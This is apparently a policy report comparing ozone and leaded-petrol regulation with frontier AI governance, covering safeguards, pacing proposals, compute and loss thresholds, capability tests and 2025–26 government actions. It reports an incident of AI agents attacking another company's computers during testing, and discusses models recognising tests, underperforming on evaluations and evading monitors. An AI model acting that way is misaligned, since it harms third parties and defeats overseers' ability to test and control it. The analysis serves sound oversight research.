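| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaning, soldering that needs no cleaning | Adopted from 1988, ahead of the treaty's cuts |
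| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a | Candidate in 1976, commercial production planned for 1990 |

Pielke's account fits the first row best, and Parson's fits the last two. The solvent case also shows that producers are an unreliable source on what their customers can do without. Andersen and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually needed no fluorine-based replacement.

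### The technology panel

After adopting the Montreal Protocol, governments needed to know how much further they could cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty required them to consult expert panels, one of which, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on alternatives. According to UNEP, it brought together 110 experts from 22 countries for its first report in 1989.

The panel's organisers decided that companies had most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a working group for each main use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration or solvents, and staffed it largely with engineers from companies that bought the chemicals. They excluded CFC makers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them. Each group judged which processes could replace the chemicals in its field and how quickly.

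Parson argues that companies took the unusual step of lending their best engineers to the people writing rules against them because the treaty already required them to halve their use of CFCs and they expected stricter limits. The working groups were protected from competition law and could solve problems that even the largest firms could not solve alone. Members also learned where the market was going. They shared enough expertise to catch one another's exaggerations, and their employers had different interests. A company with a new solvent to sell might want a fast change, but the companies that would have to pay for it did not.

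The groups often reported that users could cut further and sooner than expected, and they usually turned out to be right or even too cautious. Governments then had a specific figure that industry's own engineers had endorsed, so companies found it hard to argue that a tighter limit was impossible. The engineers also took the new methods back to their industries, which made the next cut easier.

For example, 90 per cent of emissions of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, came from testing equipment and training firefighters. The two chairs of the halon committee were well placed to stop this, because one ran the US Air Force's programme to give up halons and the other led the committee that wrote the American fire-safety standard for them. Governments ended halon production in industrial countries in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production there.

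The panel had failures too. Parson found that when members thought they could block further controls, they contributed little and the reports were weak, which supports the view that the panel's success depended on the threat of rules. Andersen and colleagues, writing partly about their own achievements, admit that the foam committee promoted fluorine-based chemicals too strongly and that the refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons.

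### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Chemists already knew that ethanol would also stop knocking, and refiners later learned to get a similar result by processing the oil further. Doctors warned from the start that lead was a poison, but refiners kept using it for another half-century because it was the cheapest option.

The change began with a smog rule in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust of new cars by 90 per cent. Carmakers said they could not meet the deadline and won a delay, but they fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models. A converter passes the exhaust over platinum and similar metals, which turn the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. The engineer Eugene Houdry had designed one for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol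 coats the metals and ruins them. The EPA therefore ordered larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

The agency also limited lead to protect people's health, and in 1985 it ordered refiners to remove about 90 per cent of the lead that remained in leaded petrol. Some suppliers did not comply even with the earlier limits. Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of big companies, reports that the Justice Department sued DuPont in 1988 for $9.2 million over petrol from its plant in Carteret, New Jersey. An EPA official said some of it contained up to four times the legal amount of lead.

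Leaded petrol stayed on sale much longer where nobody pressed refiners to remove the lead. In many poorer countries most cars had no converter to protect, and a state refinery would have had to buy new equipment. More than 100 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, 46 years after American carmakers adopted converters. Innospec, which made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales.

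This case supports Parson's side more clearly than ozone does, because refiners had alternatives for decades and ignored them. Technology still played a part, since the converter gave every owner of a new car a reason to avoid lead, but carmakers fitted converters only because a law required cleaner exhaust.

### When the substitute does harm

HFC-134a does not deplete the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. It was still a large improvement on CFC-12, for which the figure is about 10,200. The new problem was that HFC use would grow, because hundreds of millions of people were about to buy air conditioners.

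Regulators cannot easily correct such a mistake without discouraging the next substitute. In 1990 DuPont told Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, would put companies off investing in them, but Congress limited them anyway. A company needs some years of sales to recover the cost of a new factory, and a government that promises those years may have to tolerate a harm it discovers in the meantime.

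In 2009 Guus Velders and colleagues estimated how much warming the world could avoid by limiting HFCs. Andersen and colleagues credit that paper with motivating the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which industrial countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Here too, rules helped create the substitute. In 2006 the European Union passed a law against strong greenhouse gases in the air conditioners of new cars, and Honeywell and DuPont then developed a refrigerant with a very small warming effect. A replacement was therefore already on the market when governments negotiated in Kigali.

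The new refrigerant breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts a very long time in water. A government that approves a substitute for one hazard should expect to check it later for others.

### A substitute for a hazardous AI model

A substitute for a dangerous frontier model would have to be a safer way of giving users most of what they want from it, whereas some ozone-depleting chemicals could be replaced with slightly different molecules.

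In frontier AI, the closest thing to a substitute is a model with safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check both the requests and the answers. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them want to make a weapon. A filter that stops 99 of the 100 but also blocks 1 per cent of everyone else will turn away about 10,000 students, doctors and researchers. The safeguarded model is a good substitute if the developer can lower that number without letting more of the 100 through. Otherwise, the developer will be under pressure to loosen the filter.

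A developer can also restrict release. It might offer only the organisations that maintain a piece of software a model that finds flaws in it, which would keep some of the most valuable uses and give up the mass market. But restricted release does not prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time and had not released them to anyone.

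Slower development would address that danger, because researchers would have longer to find faults in each model before building a stronger one. People could keep using the models they already had, but those waiting for better ones would be worse off, including patients who might have benefited from faster medical research.

The electronics companies found that many circuit boards did not need cleaning. Some AI customers may similarly find that a smaller and less dangerous model meets their needs.

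### Company leaders call for a slower pace

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for slower AI development, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal with fanatical persistence. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

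Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
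3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs help from governments, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation, calling for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It still rejected a complete pause as neither possible nor desirable.

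That month, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that companies slow down without shrinking by moving computing power away from research on stronger models, with outside auditors checking the move. In its hypothetical example, the share of computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to 51 per cent. If customers wanted the extra capacity, the company would earn more from its existing models. It would also fall behind any rival that did not do the same.

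Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public, and the company could drop any part that became inconvenient. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, have power because the law puts them in the banks. Evaluators invited by a company may hope to work for it, or may be too poorly paid and understaffed to challenge it.

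### How far the DuPont comparison goes

DuPont benefited from supporting a treaty, and the treaty worked. The company's motives mattered less because governments set the limits. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce and, against DuPont's wishes, voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22. This suggests that Karpf is right to worry about who writes and enforces the rules, but that a company's self-interest is no reason to reject its support.

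AI companies resemble DuPont in wanting rules that also bind their rivals, but their position is worse in other respects. DuPont wanted to replace a product that made little money with one that would make more, whereas an AI company that adds safeguards or slows down is holding back its main source of growth. DuPont's customers hardly noticed the price of the gas in a refrigerator, but a business that relies on an AI model will notice if the model improves more slowly than a competitor's. Chemists could also learn most of what they needed to know about a new refrigerant by testing it on animals for two years, while no comparable test can yet show that a safeguard will hold against people trying to get around it.

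With AI, it is also harder to define what a substitute would replace. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence among technologies so varied that a rule covering the whole category may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. CFC-12 was the same molecule in every refrigerator that used it, whereas a single AI model can be used both to fix software and to attack it.

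In Parson's account, members of the ozone technology panel stopped sharing what they knew when the stakes for individual firms became too high. This suggests that engineers from rival AI companies could still work together on blocking requests for help with biological weapons, a narrow problem that all of them face and whose solution would not decide any company's fortunes. Advice on how fast each company may develop new models would be much harder to agree on, because almost any recommendation would help some companies at the expense of others.

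### Evidence on the order of cause

Historians could compare DuPont's research budgets for 1975 to 1990 with its managers' private forecasts of regulation to see whether spending followed the threat of rules or laboratory results. They could also test whether the prospect of substitutes led to rules, by checking whether any government asked for deeper cuts after September 1986 and gave DuPont's five-year promise as a reason. If several did, Pielke's claim would be stronger, even though the substitutes themselves came later.

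For AI, researchers can start collecting the evidence now. They could ask companies each year what they spend on safeguards, what they think safeguards can achieve and which laws they expect. If spending jumps when a legislature takes up a bill and falls when the bill fails, the prospect of rules is driving the spending. If legislators act only after a company has shown that a safeguard is cheap and effective, available safeguards are prompting the rules. A law that applied only above a certain size of company or model would help most, because researchers could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it.

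## Whether frontier AI risk can be measured in a unit governments can regulate

A law that applies only to the most powerful AI models needs a number to separate them from the rest. Legislators have so far used training compute, while companies and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Of the five tests of a good control variable, the three that matter most here are whether it is closely linked to harm, easy to check and hard to game.

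### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numerical settings called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts them as it works through text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

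For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model would be just over this threshold, so its developer would have to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the number used to train the example model.

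Inspectors could check a large training run fairly easily. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 of them for about three months. Few companies own that many chips, and the electricity they use would be hard to hide.

Compute is a much weaker guide to harm, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about a sixth as many a year later.

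| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). A model trained at the European threshold could then match one trained at the Californian threshold 15 months earlier. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would take about 25 months, still less time than the European Union needed to pass the AI Act.

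Some frontier models are already below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 still applies to a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, but the company doesn't have to publish the law's safety report for models below it.

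Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a rival would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it.

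Officials can lower a threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. But a threshold that fell sixfold every year would soon cover many models far from the frontier. Developers can also get around a limit on training compute by letting a model work longer on each question, or by training a small model to imitate a large one.

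### Pretraining loss

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss would be:

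(0.11 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.73

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI calls this loss measure log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for loss, a measure of prediction error, for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone. He expected further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be.

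Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have become obsolete. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own figures in response.

Kaplan had three objections to using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

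- **Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score too, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- **Developers could game it.** They could change the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost.
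- **It could push research in a riskier direction.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

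Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. It uses 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the finding would transfer neatly, since companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

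Comparing different companies' models is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 700 for each. A model that splits the page into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70, while a model that splits it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.50. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

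*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that even a fair comparison can favour the wrong model. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right with near certainty but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.0001, so its loss is 0.92. The second gets seven right, always giving its preferred answer a probability of 0.6, and has a loss of 0.63. The second model is less accurate but has the lower loss, because the first model's one confident mistake raises its loss so much.

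*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to examine the company's training methods and data, and sometimes retrain the model to bring out abilities it had not shown.

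Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a limit, so progress could jump if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods. They still think the proposal would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could tighten a first standard later. They would prefer one that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

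### Tests of dangerous capability

Some tests measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause a particular harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. In their safety frameworks, developers specify in advance which model abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards.

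This result is far closer to harm than a count of operations, but it is slow and expensive to get, and it is imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 31 points, so a regulator whose limit was 15 points could not tell whether the model had passed. If the company gave the model new tools during the trial, the trial would have to start again.

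Written questions are much cheaper, but models soon get nearly all of them right. On MMLU, a test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores can hardly go any higher, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A law that named such a test would need a new test every few years.

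METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, uses a measure that has no maximum. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h ÷ t)))

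Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Suppose that a model's 50 per cent horizon, h, is 8 hours and k is 0.6. The model would succeed on about 86 per cent of one-hour tasks. If a regulator asked for 80 per cent reliability instead, the model's horizon would be about 1.6 hours. Both horizons are correct, but a rule would have to specify one. The more cautious choice depends on whether officials fear a model that usually succeeds or one that succeeds occasionally.

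Officials can learn something from a time horizon about how much a model could do without supervision, which matters for cyberattacks and loss of control, but little about whether the model would help a novice with biology. Time horizons also become harder to measure as models improve, because somebody has to design tasks that take several days and pay experts to do them.

Different measures of general ability tend to agree on the broad trend. Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index that combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

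### How far AI speeds up AI research

A regulator worried that AI will take over its own development could try to measure this shift directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported internal data showing that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published measures of AI-led research, oversight of its agents and its use of computing power.

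AI can do most of the coding in a research project without speeding up the project much. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of a project's time, and AI does 90 per cent of the coding instantly. The project then takes 27 per cent less time, which makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. A company could truthfully report either that AI does 90 per cent of its coding or that AI makes its research 1.4 times as fast.

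Surveying staff doesn't help much. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey offered little evidence about overall risk, because of its framing, small sample and broad questions, and because people are poor at estimating such effects.

Measures of oversight relate more directly to what could go wrong. A company might report what fraction of its agents' actions a monitor checks, or how many serious incidents the monitor missed but people later found. Such figures can also mislead, because a company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them.

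Here is how the main candidates compare.

| Candidate | Link to harm | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak, and weaker each year | Good for very large runs | Fair, but longer running time and imitation get around it |
| Pretraining loss | Moderate, but blind to reinforcement learning | Fair, with a shared test text | Poor without expert auditors |
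| Dangerous-capability tests | Close, for one kind of harm | Slow and expensive | Poor if the model does not show its full ability |
| Task time horizon | Moderate, for unsupervised work | Harder as tasks get longer | Fair, though developers can train on similar tasks |
| AI's effect on research speed | Close, for loss of control | Poor without internal records | Poor if the company chooses the definition |

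### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that advanced models can often recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Ozone chemists did not have this problem when they studied CFC-11 in the laboratory. Pachocki expected models to become better at recognising tests as they improve.

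If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, some measures are affected more than others. A count of the operations used in training does not depend on the model's behaviour at all, and pretraining loss depends on it very little. Tests of dangerous capability are affected more, because a model might perform below its ability. Tests of whether a model follows instructions are affected most, because a model that behaves well only when observed would pass them.

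Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and switch the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers had already found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with records of its behaviour in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. A model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone at the company intending it. It may also behave well in millions of ordinary conversations but dangerously in a situation that has not yet come up.

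### Evidence that companies can withhold

Companies also hold most of the evidence about their own models. CFC producers had commercial secrets too, but independent scientists could measure the gases in the air.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that a company may let outsiders see a great deal, but they may be able to publish little of it. METR took no payment, and its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

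METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

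According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list what it could not discuss.

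The public version of a company's report can also give a different impression from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

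The redactions are a greater obstacle for the public than for a government. Medicines regulators routinely examine drug companies' confidential data, and an AI regulator with similar powers could do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. An international agreement would be harder, because each government would want to verify figures that its rivals' companies regard as their most valuable secrets. Some companies will publish a single number voluntarily. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

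### Whether capability is a good enough guide to harm

Rules based on capability don't require a perfect measure. The European and Californian thresholds determine which models get closer scrutiny, and if officials include a model by mistake, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. Officials can then use slower tests to decide what else the developer must do. Kaplan also wanted to use several measures together: loss, overall ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and the effect on AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these than a single measure.

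O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss does not track real-world risk or tool misuse, and cannot predict what an agent will do with access to other software. O'Shei proposes testing how models complete tasks, respect access limits and behave in isolated environments.

Much of this objection applies to any measure of general ability. One company might offer its strongest model only to a hundred vetted hospitals, while another releases a weaker one that anybody can download and strip of its safeguards. The weaker model could easily do more harm. In this respect AI is more like sulphur than CFCs, because the harm from a model, like the harm from sulphur, depends on where it ends up.

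The objection is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because vetting customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. For loss of control, general ability is a better guide to the danger, though the company's monitoring and the access it gives its agents also matter.

Capability is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for scrutiny than as a limit on development. A trigger can be wrong by a factor of two and still identify most of the models that officials should examine. A limit with the same error could stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, and companies would have much more reason to manipulate the measurement.

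### What would change either side's mind

A register of incidents would most directly test whether capability scores are a reasonable guide to risk. Companies would report their serious incidents and near misses per million hours of agent use, along with the model's capability score, its safeguards and what it could access. If scores predicted incident rates well across companies, critics would have to accept capability as a reasonable guide. If models with similar scores had incident rates that differed tenfold, and the difference depended on safeguards or access, regulators should instead write rules about how companies use models. The register would have to include near misses because officials cannot wait for enough catastrophes to find a pattern.

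For biological misuse, researchers could run the trial with novices on several models of similar general ability. If the models all helped novices about equally, regulators could use an inexpensive score of general ability to decide which models need closer attention. If the results varied widely, the score would be little help, and each model would need its own trial.

The dispute over pretraining loss would be the easiest to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic already have the losses and final scores of their own models, so an auditor could use that data to repeat Ivanov's analysis. If scores at a fixed loss were rising almost as fast as the scores of frontier models, Pachocki's limit would slow progress very little. If they were hardly rising, Kaplan's first objection would be much weaker.

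## Which view explains what governments have done about AI since 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's order asking AI developers to test their models for safety. Less than 18 months later, his administration was deciding when OpenAI could release a new model. Experts still disagreed about the worst risks of AI, and no AI system had caused a disaster that could explain the change.

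### State and European rules in 2025

While the federal government was removing rules, California and New York were adding them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, roughly follows these recommendations and applies to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

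This sequence fits Haas's view, because politicians who were unsure what to do consulted experts and took much of their advice. The experts agreed on a remedy but not on the size of the risk. The remedy also required little new work from the biggest developers, who already published safety frameworks. The laws largely made this voluntary practice mandatory.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that companies can follow to comply, and it covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, by up to 16 months, but not the safety duties for general-purpose models. National costs may explain the difference, since most frontier developers are American, while thousands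 of European companies would have to follow the rules on high-risk uses.

### The cyber findings of April 2026

Most accounts trace the American change of course to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's researchers described it as strikingly capable at computer security tasks (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected companies, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

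On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model, Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The bankers heard the warning before any government laboratory had published test results for the model.

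Britain's AI Security Institute soon did so, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

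With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. This uncertainty matters little to a bank, because an attacker can keep trying. A more serious limitation is that the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

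Other experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But officials had some evidence of their own. An American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws, some within hours, in highly sensitive government computer systems during a joint test with intelligence agencies. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit the flaws that quickly, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

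After a White House briefing that month, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope with the attacks. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* dates the administration's response from the call with the companies. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

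### Executive Order 14409

By May the White House was drafting an order to let security agencies test advanced models before release. Companies would submit their models voluntarily, up to 90 days in advance. Trump invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, then called it off while some were already travelling. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

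*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the cancellation to last-minute calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's AI adviser until March. He reportedly warned that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft.

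On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main provisions for AI models are as follows.

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
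- Developers and officials choose together which partners get early access.
- Nothing in these arrangements authorises compulsory licences or approval before release.

The order is based on the president's general authority and cites no statute that would let officials compel a developer to take part. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

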